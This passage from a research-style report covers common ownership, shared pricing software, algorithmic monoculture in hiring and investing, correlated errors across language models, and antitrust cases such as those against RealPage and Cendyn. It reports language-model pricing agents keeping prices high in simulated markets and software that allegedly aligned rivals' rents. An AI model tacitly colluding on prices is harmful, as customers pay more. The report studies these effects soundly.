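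*Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Antón, Ederer and colleagues, 2023) develops a more precise mechanism based on pay. According to an earlier version of the paper, bonuses tied to performance make managers work harder to cut costs, and a firm with lower costs produces more and charges less, which hurts its rivals. An investor who owns several competing firms therefore wants weaker bonuses than someone who owns only one.

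In the two-firm example, competing firms earn 0.401 each if each unit costs 0.1 to make. If a manager cuts one firm's cost to zero, its profit rises by 0.061 and its rival's falls by 0.017. Suppose the manager needs a bonus of 0.05 to make that effort. An owner of only that firm would pay it, but an owner of both would not, because the firms' combined profit rises by only 0.045.

Antón and colleagues stress in a 2021 draft that this mechanism works without communication between shareholders and firms or coordination between the firms. Managers don't need to know what else their shareholders own. Backus and colleagues report that the evidence comes partly from firms that joined a stock index, which changes who owns them. They report that pay then differed in ways consistent with weaker competition.

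Antón and colleagues show that common ownership can raise prices through higher costs instead of higher markups, depending on how a firm is organised and how passive its owners are. The cereal test cannot rule out this effect because it looks for excess markups and would count the higher costs of slack management as ordinary costs.

A vendor could have a similar effect without programming its software to raise prices. If it earns nothing extra when one client takes customers from another, it has little reason to develop features that help clients undercut each other. This is an inference from the pay theory, and no study described here tests it.

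### Possible benefits of common ownership

By the same arithmetic, common ownership can encourage research when firms copy each other's inventions. Suppose research at one firm cuts the cost per unit from 0.1 to zero, and the rival quickly copies the method. Each firm's profit rises by 0.043 before the expense of the research. If the research costs 0.06, neither firm would pay for it alone, but an investor who owns both would want it done because their combined profit would rise by 0.087 before that expense.

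If the firms still compete on price, the price falls from 0.73 to 0.67 and customers gain too. But the investor may prefer higher prices. In this example, customers lose their gain from the cheaper method if each firm gives its rival's profit a weight above about 0.27 when setting prices. Shared innovation is therefore a good argument for common ownership only if the firms cooperate on research but not on prices.

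Owners with broad portfolios also have interests outside the industry. An investor in airlines may also own hotels, which do better when more people fly, so the investor has a reason to want lower fares. Broad portfolios also spread risk, and Dennis and colleagues warn that limits on common ownership would make it harder for funds to do this for people saving for retirement.

*Characteristics Design* (2026) points out that rival firms with common owners can soften competition by making their products less alike, as well as by producing less. Greater variety raises markups but can also give firms more reason to produce, so welfare could rise or fall. A shared AI model might not bring the benefit of greater variety, since copies of a model were poor at choosing differently in the matching experiments.

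### Batteries that share bidding software

*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) applies the idea of a profit weight directly to software vendors. It examines large batteries in Australia's electricity market, where an auction sets the price every five minutes. The batteries charge when power is cheap and sell it back in the evening. Most owners use software that turns their goals and limits into bids. Tesla and Fluence supply the software for about two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software Eschenbaum could identify.

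In the later part of the study, offers from batteries in the same region had an average correlation of 0.37 if they shared a software vendor and 0.23 if they did not. Shared forecasts could produce this difference even if the software maximised each owner's profit separately, so Eschenbaum looked for a pattern that shared forecasts would not explain.

For the test, Eschenbaum took energy that a battery hadn't sold because it was offered just above the market price, lowered part of that offer to the market price, and reran the auction with a close replica of the official software. Suppose the lower offer would have earned the battery's owner $100 more but cost other owners with the same bidding software $150. Software that maximised the owner's profit would have made the lower offer, but software with a profit weight above two-thirds would not, because it would have counted the others' loss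 as more than $100.

Eschenbaum reran auctions with 49,481 such changes, almost all of them in the energy market, and accounted for the value of keeping energy for later. The best-fitting weight was close to 1 when a vendor's software controlled between about 30 and 70 percent of the battery capacity priced near the market price. Below 30 percent, there was no sign of a positive weight. Above 70 percent, one owner usually held most of the vendor's batteries, which left too few cases to test. Eschenbaum estimates the cost to consumers at $5.5 million a year.

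Several checks support the result. Eschenbaum formed 500 comparison groups from batteries with different software, matched for number and size, and none explained the bids as well as the batteries that shared a vendor. The pattern was strongest in bids submitted within 15 minutes of the auction, when price forecasts are accurate, so forecasting errors are unlikely to explain it. The method also avoids the airline dispute because it calculates each rival's loss directly instead of using an index of market shares.

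The result describes the bids' behavior, not what the vendors intended or programmed. Even at the best-fitting weight, most of the forgone profit remains unexplained. The threshold is also puzzling, because a vendor that had deliberately programmed its software to protect all its clients would presumably do so with a 20 percent share as well. Eschenbaum identified the software from public sources and could not see whether an owner had changed vendors.

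This study and the rent study by Calder-Wang and Kim are the most direct evidence that rivals with the same vendor can act as if they gave weight to each other's profits. Both concern specialised software, and neither shows that rivals would do the same if they shared only a foundation model.

### Which contracts give a vendor a profit weight

Shareholders care about several firms' profits because they own part of each. A vendor usually owns no part of its clients, but its fees can also make it care about their profits. The table applies the profit-weight formula to common ways of paying for software, assuming that the vendor sets prices for rival clients A and B and wants only to maximise its fees. The results are inferences from the arithmetic, not findings about actual contracts.

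| How clients pay | Weight on B's profit when pricing for A |
|---|---|
| **Flat fee or charge per use** | None from the fee itself |
| **1 percent of profit from each** | 1 |
| **2 percent of profit from A, 1 percent from B** | 0.5 |
| **Only A pays a share of profit** | 0 |
| **A pays a bonus for out-earning B, and B pays a flat fee** | −1 |

The size of the vendor's profit share doesn't matter if both clients pay the same rate. A vendor that takes 1 percent of each client's profit wants the same prices as an investor who owns both companies outright. If each client paid an equal bonus for out-earning the other, the bonuses would cancel out, and the vendor would have no reason to help either one compete.

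A commission on revenue works differently because the vendor ignores its clients' costs. In the two-firm example, such a vendor always prefers a price of 1.00. If each unit costs 0.2, the competitive price is 0.80, so the commission pushes the price up. If each unit costs 0.6, the competitive price is 1.07, and the commission pushes it down. Revenue commissions are therefore more worrying for hotel rooms, which cost little to fill for one more night, than for petrol, where fuel and tax make up most of the price.

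Even with flat fees, renewals could create a positive weight. If clients renew whenever their profit exceeds last year's, the vendor keeps more of them by raising everyone's profit. Harrington's models give a different result because clients in them compare their profit with what they would earn by leaving.

The goal programmed into the software matters as much as the fee. A vendor on a flat fee might program its software to maximise total revenue across all clients in a city, which gives each client's revenue equal weight. It could also select for joint profit unintentionally, even if the code never refers to rivals, by testing the software in simulated markets where every seller uses it and keeping the version with the highest average profit. Tian's experiment, in which a language model rewrote two sellers' shared instructions to improve their profits, came close to this kind of selection.

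Companies that sell foundation models mostly charge by subscription or by the amount of text processed, which creates no profit weight. A firm that builds a pricing product on such a model and takes a share of its clients' profits would have one. The risk would then come from that firm's contracts with its clients, so switching to a different foundation model would not remove it.

### Motive and control

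Common owners have a clear motive to raise prices but little direct contact with pricing decisions. A vendor's software recommends or sets the price itself, but the vendor may gain nothing from raising it. The cereal result is therefore poor evidence that shared vendors are harmless, because the shareholders' wishes may not have reached the people who set prices. The airline results are equally poor evidence that vendors do harm, since most vendors lack the shareholders' motive.

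A manager who cares about a rival's profit does not want to undercut that rival, but a vendor's client cares only about its own profit and may gain by overriding a high recommended price. Whether clients do so depends on how easily they can check the advice. A hotel manager can test a lower rate for a weekend, but a battery owner would have to second-guess the software in 288 auctions a day, and Eschenbaum thinks owners rarely try.

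## Measurements of how alike AI models are, and what sameness costs

Firms that rely on the same model can harm themselves even if neither they nor the vendor wants high prices. Economists call this reliance algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Most of the theory is about hiring, where employers compete for the same people.

### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

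Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that monoculture can cause harm without a sudden disaster. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. They choose in random order, and each hires the candidate it ranks highest among those left. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or one from a vendor's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than a recruiter, but both firms get the same ranking if they both use it.

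Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter identifies the right order half the time and otherwise ranks at random. The algorithm identifies it 53 percent of the time. Each cell gives the average value of Firm 1's hire, then Firm 2's.

| | Firm 2 uses a recruiter | Firm 2 uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses a recruiter** | 1.271, 1.271 | 1.262, 1.295 |
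| **Firm 1 uses the algorithm** | 1.295, 1.262 | 1.265, 1.265 |

A firm hires better people with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both firms use it, both do slightly worse than if they had kept their recruiters. The payoffs have the same structure as those in the price game, except that no customers gain from the firms' loss.

The firm that hires first benefits from the algorithm's better ranking, and its hire is worth 1.53 on average instead of 1.50. The firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, worth 1.00 on average. If both firms had used their own recruiters, the second firm's hire would have been worth 1.04. The second firm does worse with the algorithm because both firms are exposed to the same mistakes, whereas a second recruiter may spot a good candidate whom the first one missed.

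Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm will create this trap if two conditions hold. One is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that the firm hiring second does better when the firm hiring first chooses less accurately.

The theorem doesn't show that the trap is common. In this example, the trap exists only if the algorithm gets the order right between about 52.6 and 54.2 percent of the time. An algorithm more accurate than that improves hiring overall, even though the firms share it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets.

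### Who gains when employers read the same source

Ballestero and colleagues give an example with many applicants, half of them highly productive. Two firms each have jobs for a quarter of the applicants. A firm's AI agent can read either CVs or reference letters, which are equally informative. Either source gives each applicant a score equal to 1 if they are productive and 0 if not, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1.

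If both agents read the CVs, both firms see the same scores and make offers to the same half of the applicants, those who score above 0.5. About 69 percent of productive applicants pass, compared with 31 percent of the others, so 69 percent of each firm's new staff are highly productive. If one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, each applicant has two separate chances, so the firms can raise the cutoff to about 1.05 and still fill their jobs. About 73 percent of productive applicants then pass at least once, compared with 27 percent of the others, and the share of new staff who are highly productive rises to 73 percent.

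Applicants may see this differently. When the agents read the same source, everyone who gets an offer gets one from both firms and can choose between them. When the agents read different sources, only about a quarter of the people hired have a choice, and about 63 percent of those hired end up at the firm they prefer.

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends this reasoning to markets with many firms. If firms judge applicants independently and very large errors are rare, almost everyone hired is among the best applicants, even if each firm's judgment is poor. An applicant needs only one score above the cutoff, but with many firms the cutoff is so high that weak applicants almost never reach it. If the firms share one judgment, its errors affect who gets hired at every firm.

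In their model, monoculture therefore hurts firms but helps applicants on average, because everyone hired gets their first choice. Weak applicants are more likely to be hired. Some strong applicants are more likely to get their favorite job, but also more likely to get no job. People who can submit only a few applications are at less of a disadvantage to those who send many, since extra applications add little when every firm evaluates applicants the same way.

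The model fixes the number of jobs, so the number of people without one doesn't change. A fixed number is reasonable for university places but not for loans, because a bank that turns down a good borrower doesn't have to lend to somebody else.

### How often models make the same mistake

These theories matter in practice only if different firms' models make errors on the same cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public sets of multiple-choice answers, one from 71 models on 14,042 questions and the other from 349 models on 12,032. They compared models in pairs, counting only the questions both had answered wrongly, so that shared knowledge would not count as similarity.

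When both models in a pair were wrong, those in the smaller group gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the larger group, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. More accurate models shared more errors.

Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and the study has no human test-takers for comparison. Kim and colleagues also note that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although better models may agree on wrong answers that are nearly right.

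They then had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated a quarter of the pairs by hand. The models' deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. This figure is harder to interpret because such ratings are subjective. If a researcher gave a résumé an unusually low rating, every model would seem to make the same error.

### Similar answers to open questions

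Firms also use language models for tasks with no correct answer, such as naming a product or describing a hotel. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. Software then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For the 25 models they report in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced identical mottos for a self-help page.

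Jiang and colleagues use the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference point. But two slogans for the same phone case will resemble each other more than a slogan resembles a recipe, whoever writes them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares answers to the same request that express different ideas. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8. The lower scores that Jiang and colleagues found between models are thus no higher than different ideas would produce. Some excess similarity remains, because the same-request answers in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

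Schaeffer and colleagues also reexamined the best-known example, in which models wrote a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had reported two groups of answers, in which time was a river or a weaver. In a new test of 15 models, 81 percent of answers mentioned a river, 14 percent mentioned a weaver, and the rest used many rarer images. The river's share was 90 percent in answers from 43 other models, which Jiang and colleagues supplied. The answers did concentrate on one idea, but it was wrong to describe them as two groups. Nobody has given the same requests to people, so the studies don't show whether a firm's staff would write more varied text.

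### Rejection by every employer

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied real decisions by one vendor, pymetrics. Between 2018 and 2022, its software screened 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played short online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a program to recognise people who played like its current employees. The programs recommended against 42 percent of applications on average, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

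Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 percent got a negative recommendation every time. If each program had independently rejected 42 percent of applicants, the figure would have been about 3 percent. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 percent got a negative recommendation every time, which would have been extremely rare with independent decisions at the same rate. Bommasani and colleagues instead used each position's actual rejection rate, and they also found significantly more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce.

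In most of these cases, the employers used different programs. Different employers shared only 42 programs, and few applicants were assessed by the same one at two companies. The programs mainly had their data in common, because pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. Two firms with separately trained models can therefore still make the same decisions if one vendor supplies the data to both.

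However, not all the excess rejections are errors. Some applicants may suit few of the jobs they apply for, and careful human recruiters would also reject them repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues respond by citing an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. Repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if the companies decided independently. But the researchers had made the applications equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every company to reject. The comparison therefore can't show whether the excess rejections come from shared mistakes or shared good judgment.

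A simulation suggests that the vendor's recommendations were far from uniform. When Bommasani and colleagues had 495 of the programs assess 939 applicants, even the least successful applicant got 52 positive recommendations. But people would have had to apply to 25 of the programs relevant to them to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

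Sameness can also harm particular groups. Across all positions, the programs recommended Black applicants 90 percent as often as white applicants, which passes the usual US threshold of 80 percent. But 11 percent of positions fell below that threshold for Black applicants, and those positions received 26 percent of all applications from Black candidates. An average across a vendor's whole business can miss these disparities.

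### Cooperation varies by vendor and version

Models that share errors can still behave differently when choosing between cooperating and competing. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers made 826,990 decisions across 38 games. Success at coordination games ranged only from 62 to 85 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has the structure of the price game, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

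Affonso concludes that the vendor best predicts cooperation, but model size accounts for part of the apparent difference between vendors. The widest gap is between a small, cheap model and a flagship. Among larger models, GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 56 percent and Anthropic's top four models about 70 percent. Anthropic's small models cooperated 39 to 40 percent of the time.

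Cooperation also changed greatly between generations. In OpenAI's "Mini" line, it fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o to 39 percent in GPT-4.1 and 6 percent in GPT-5. In Google's "Flash" line, it rose from 8 percent in version 2.0 to 57 percent in version 3. If two rivals' products run on the same vendor's model, an update could simultaneously make both firms more or less likely to undercut each other, without a decision by either.

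How this would affect prices is uncertain. GPT-5 Nano was the least cooperative model in these games, yet in Lee's simulated markets it charged more than the monopoly price. A prisoner's dilemma gives a model two choices with known payoffs, whereas a seller has to work out which prices are profitable. A model may therefore keep prices high by mistake, even if it never intends to cooperate.

### What a firm gains by changing vendor

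Two firms gain some variety by using different models. In the smaller of the two groups of models that Kim and colleagues studied, pairs of models gave different answers to about 40 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Choosing models from different developers adds little further variety. Models from the same developer agreed on errors only 2 percentage points more than models from different developers in the smaller group, and 7 points more in the larger group.

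Switching to a more accurate model can cancel that gain. In the smaller group, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with other models on errors about 5 points more often. Changing vendors does not guarantee a different model either. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

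In a simulated job market, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest for the same job. If all firms use one model, the same quarter gets every interview and 75 percent of applicants get none. With 20 firms using 20 different models, about 20 percent still got none. If the firms had chosen at random, that share would have been below 1 percent. Using several models from one company was only slightly worse than using a random mix of models.

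The firms themselves did best when each used the latest model from one of five companies, although those models shared more errors than a random mix. Accuracy mattered more than variety, as in the hiring example when the algorithm is good enough. An employer therefore has little reason to choose a less accurate model for the sake of variety, even if applicants would benefit. Variety helped even less reliably with prices, as Lee found no significant overall difference between markets where firms used the same model and markets where they used different ones.

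### Investors who ask the same chatbot

Financial regulators worry that investors who consult the same model will buy and sell together. Shared mistakes move market prices, while independent ones largely cancel out. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) tests this by comparing trading in 2,340 stocks during 21 full ChatGPT outages with trading at the same times of day on the five trading days before each outage. The outages occurred during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024.

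Individual investors made about 6 percent fewer trades during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that some relied on it. Stocks also moved together less. A single common factor explained 11 percent of the variation in five-minute returns across the market, down from 17 percent. Overall volatility was 9 percent lower, and the part common to the whole market fell by 28 percent.

When ChatGPT was working, prices followed heavy selling by individuals for several minutes and then reversed within days. This suggests overreaction, because if ChatGPT had made everyone better informed, prices should have moved together and stayed at their new level. Heavy buying showed no such reversal, so the evidence of shared error applies only to selling.

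The timing of the outages is a strength, because investors didn't choose when ChatGPT would fail. But the study had no data on what anyone asked ChatGPT, what it answered or who traded. Some of the calm may have come from less trading rather than more independent trading. Ballestero and colleagues also cite a 2026 working paper by Cao, Wang and Yang, *When AI Fails*, as field evidence that access to generative AI has produced a monoculture in the cryptocurrency market.

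A laboratory study by two Federal Reserve economists, writing in a personal capacity, seems to contradict this. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) used four language models to repeat an experiment first run with human finance professionals. Each trader got a private hint about an asset's value, correct 70 percent of the time, and saw the earlier trades. Traders herded if they ignored the hint and followed the crowd. In the version where herding could be profitable, the professionals herded in 6 percent of decisions and the models never did. The models followed their own hints 97 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the professionals.

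The models had mostly failed to account for the earlier trades. Herding would have been the most profitable choice in 37 percent of their decisions, and when the researchers guided them toward maximum profit, they herded 47 percent of the time. Each trader also had a separate hint, which three of the four models always followed, so traders using those three would all have made the same trade if they had read the same news story. The experiment measures imitation, but the danger of a shared model is that investors act alike without watching each other.

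The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in April 2026 that the financial system had not yet adopted generative AI in a way that would pose systemic risk, according to Advisor Perspectives' *I Built an AI Trading Platform in Six Days. That's Terrifying* (2026). This conclusion is compatible with the outage results, which concern individuals' trades over minutes and hours.

### When similar products make prices fall

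Sameness can also lower prices. *AI as a Centripetal Technology* (Turegeldinova, Amralinova and colleagues, 2025) models two firms whose products sit at different points on a line of possible styles. Customers prefer products near their own taste but will accept a worse fit for a lower price. In the model, as generative AI improves, it pulls both products toward a common template and makes originality expensive. It also lowers the cost of each unit but raises the fixed cost of computing power and access to models.

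In the textbook version of this market, the competitive price is the unit cost plus a markup, which equals the distance between the products multiplied by the weight customers give to style. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit cost** | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| **Weight on style** | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| **Distance between products** | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| **Price** | 1.50 | 1.10 |
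| **Profit per firm before fixed costs** | 0.25 | 0.10 |

A quarter of the fall in price comes from cheaper production, and the rest comes from tougher competition, because customers see less difference between the firms. Each firm still adopts more AI than is good for the two together, because it considers its own savings but not how its adoption makes both firms less distinct.

Customers may lose the benefit if each firm's fixed costs rise above 0.10, because the market can then no longer support both firms and the remaining one could raise its price. In the version of the model with many firms, prices keep falling as AI improves, but the number of firms also falls.

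The evidence for this mechanism concerns products more than prices. Turegeldinova and colleagues cite a study which found that after Italy banned ChatGPT in April 2023, restaurants' social media posts became 2 to 15 percent less similar and drew more engagement. But they also cite a theory that predicts AI will increase variety if it is creative enough. None of this shows that restaurants competed harder on price while they had ChatGPT.

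Similar products and similar pricing rules have opposite effects on prices. Similar products make undercutting more rewarding. In the example, a firm that cuts its price by 0.10 while its rival keeps its price the same gains 10 percent of all customers before AI and 25 percent afterward. Pricing rules that always match remove that reward, as in the price game, because neither firm can win customers by cutting its price.

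A foundation model could have both effects if two hotels used it to write their descriptions and set their rates. If the software keeps the two rates equal, guests gain nothing from the hotels' similarity, because neither hotel is ever cheaper. Similarity also makes the shared pricing rule more valuable to the hotels, since they would earn very little profit if they competed. But it also gives each hotel more to gain from overriding the software and charging slightly less.

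## Court cases and laws on shared pricing tools

Two hotels that charge the same high rate may or may not have broken the law, depending on how they set it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. Neither rule covers rivals who reach similar prices independently, even if each watches the other closely. Buying the same software as a competitor is therefore not an offence in itself.

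Outsiders rarely see competitors agree on prices, so US courts let plaintiffs use circumstantial evidence. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel software, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that plaintiffs must show more than similar behavior. They also need "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would be irrational for a firm in a competitive market, or signs of an actual agreement. The first two count for less in a market with few sellers, where a firm may keep its price high simply because it expects rivals to match any cut.

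### How separate contracts can become a conspiracy

Most cases against shared pricing tools allege a hub-and-spoke arrangement. The argument has four steps:

1. Each competitor signs its own contract with the vendor.
2. Each gives the vendor private data, follows its recommendations, or both.
3. Each knows that its rivals are doing the same, and goes along with the arrangement on that understanding.
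4. That shared understanding amounts to an agreement among the competitors, which lawyers call the rim of the wheel.

An agreement among competing firms to fix prices, called the "rim" in hub-and-spoke cases, is illegal "per se", so a court will not consider business justifications. Without a rim, there are only separate contracts between the vendor and its clients, which courts usually judge under the "rule of reason" by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

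The third step is the hardest to prove. In the price game from the start of the report, a firm that prices high alone earns 1.5 instead of 2, so accepting a high recommended price suggests that it expects its rival to do the same. But as Harrington argues, a firm can benefit from buying software that predicts demand well, and from giving it private data, whatever its rivals do.

### The case against RealPage

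The fullest public record of a shared pricing tool comes from the cases against RealPage. Dozens of tenants sued the company after a 2022 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. The US Justice Department sued in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the case in January 2025.

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) summarises the government's allegations that RealPage's AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and YieldStar programs used one landlord's confidential records to recommend rents to its competitors. The records came from the software that landlords use to run their buildings, and included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. Landlords also allegedly discussed pricing strategies and private data at meetings that RealPage hosted.

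The government argued separately that RealPage had designed the software to align rents. Both programs had "guardrails", rules that overrode the normal calculation. One guardrail set a floor and a ceiling based on competitors' data, and recommendations could rise above the ceiling but never fall below the floor. Another raised the recommended rent for a type of apartment once it had reached its target occupancy. In the complaint's headings, published on the US document site govinfo, the government also alleged that declining a recommendation took more time than accepting one, and that RealPage pushed clients to approve recommendations automatically.

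RealPage's third program, LRO, relied mainly on data that landlords entered themselves, although this could include competitors' private figures. Calder-Wang and Kim found that the link between rents and neighbors' use of the same program was at least as strong for LRO as for YieldStar. This complicates the case against pooled data, since automatic pooling may not be the only cause of the link.

RealPage denies breaking the law. Its lawyer told ProPublica that the company believes its use of data has led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. It is also unclear how closely landlords followed the software. Calder-Wang and Kim cite acceptance rates of 80 to 90 percent, but according to the law firm Steptoe, the government conceded that landlords rejected most recommendations for new leases.

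### What the RealPage settlement restricts

The Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025. Newsday reported that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. The settlement needed a judge's approval, but RealPage agreed to follow its terms in the meantime.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| **Recommending a rent** | Uses only the landlord's own private data and public data, with two exceptions |
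| **Training the models** | Private data must be at least 12 months old and not from an active lease |
| **Rents as training data** | Barred, except renewal offers in one model that predicts whether tenants will renew |
| **Geography** | No distinctions finer than a state in three existing models, and none within the country in new ones |
| **Price limits** | Each landlord sets them, and they must allow equal percentage rises and cuts |
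| **Following the advice** | RealPage may not require it, reward it or make overriding it harder |
| **Automatic acceptance** | Each landlord must choose its own settings |
| **Surveys and meetings** | No new surveys of competitors, and no discussion of pricing strategies or private data at meetings |
| **Oversight** | A monitor for three years, which the government may extend by 18 months, and government access to the code |

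The terms last seven years, though the government may end them after four. The ban on using competitors' private data has two exceptions. The first covers owners of new buildings who have less than two years of records and no comparable building of their own. For them, RealPage may use records from another owner's building, but only from a different metropolitan area, and it may not use the same records for two owners in one area. The second lets RealPage keep using some survey data from before September 30, 2024.

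The rule on price limits removes the bias toward higher rents. Suppose the floor is $1,400 and the ceiling $1,600, and a landlord lets the software go 5 percent past either one. It can then recommend up to $1,680, but also as little as $1,330, which the old floor would have prevented.

These limits address the alleged sharing of data, but software could still keep rents high in two other ways. First, RealPage may still use competitors' public rents, and in experiments by Fish and colleagues, language models kept prices high when they could see only each other's past prices and their own results. Second, the age limit on training data doesn't rule out the statistical error described earlier, in which software underestimates tenants' sensitivity to rent because many landlords raised rents together.

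The government's settlement did not end the other cases. In September 2026, several states argued that they could still pursue their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). A judge cancelled the March 2027 date for the District of Columbia's jury trial (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

Renters brought their own class action in Tennessee. The judge dismissed their claim that the arrangement was illegal per se but let the case continue under the rule of reason. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that the court has approved the settlements. None of these outcomes followed a trial, so they don't establish whether the software was illegal.

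### Two hotel cases with different results

Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued over pricing software from the same vendor, Cendyn, and the courts reached opposite results. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case in August 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in April 2026. In July 2026, the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case. The Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let such a claim survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026).

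| | Las Vegas (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Mostly public, with no pooling of confidential data | Allegedly, current private rates and occupancy from all the hotels |
| **Advice** | Hotels did not have to follow it | Hotels could override it, but allegedly only in extreme circumstances, and followed it 90 percent of the time |
| **Knowledge of rivals' use** | Choosing the same vendor was not enough | Each hotel allegedly knew that the others supplied data and got advice based on it |
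| **Question on appeal** | Did each hotel's contract with the vendor restrain trade? | Had the hotels plausibly agreed with each other? |

The last row makes the conflict between the courts less direct than it looks. The guests in *Gibson* had argued both that the hotels conspired with each other and that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn harmed competition. A lower court rejected both arguments (Inside Class Actions, *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims*, 2025), but the Ninth Circuit's decision concerned the contracts. It held that higher prices after several competitors hired the same vendor did not show that the contracts had restrained competition. The Third Circuit considered the alleged agreement among the hotels in its case. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues therefore describe the conflict as only potential in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic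 Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (2026).

The Atlantic City hotels began using the software at different times over 14 years, and argued that this ruled out a common plan. The Third Circuit replied that the relevant conduct was their continued use of the software and the later parallel rise in room rates, not when each hotel adopted it. The court also gave little weight to the hotels' power to override the software, because firms that agree on prices are fixing them even if they sometimes depart from the agreed price. It acknowledged that a case might fail if firms routinely ignored the software's recommendations.

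The lower court had dismissed the case partly because the guests did not explain how the software combined the hotels' data. The Third Circuit considered this demand unreasonable, because only Cendyn could explain its code and the guests had not yet been able to obtain it.

The guests' strongest economic argument is that an empty room costs a casino-hotel more than it costs an ordinary hotel, because casino-hotels have traditionally rented rooms cheaply to bring in gamblers. Yet between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy allegedly fell by 8 percent while their room revenue rose by about 22 percent. In 2022, they rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25 percent more. The guests also cited a Cendyn executive who had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". The judges wrote that they could think of no explanation other than collusion for the hotels' failure to cut rates.

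That goes too far, because in Calder-Wang and Kim's analysis of rents, better forecasts also lead to higher prices and more vacancies when demand is strong. The figures in the ruling compare the hotels with their own past, not with similar hotels that lacked the software. Rooms also grew from about 11 to 19 percent of the city's casino industry revenue between 2017 and 2019. The higher rates could explain this, or cheap rooms could have become a less useful way to attract gamblers. At this stage, the court had to accept the guests' factual claims as true and decide only whether an agreement was plausible, so the guests must still prove those claims.

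The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, asked the court whether petrol stations that each used the same formula in their own spreadsheets would also be breaking the law. The court answered that the alleged arrangement involved much more, with hotels supplying private data to one system and receiving rates that each was confident the others would not undercut.

### Lawsuits over petrol, hamburgers and air fares

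Three proposed class actions from 2026 extend these arguments to other industries. In June, drivers sued petrol companies in California over pricing software from Kalibrate, a British firm. They allege that stations gave Kalibrate confidential data on costs and sales volumes, and that Kalibrate discouraged stations from undercutting their neighbours. They also cite a "restoration" tool that allegedly helps most stations in an area raise prices together. The defendants include Marathon, Circle K, BP and Walmart. Neither they nor Kalibrate immediately responded to the claims, according to ABC News' *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026).

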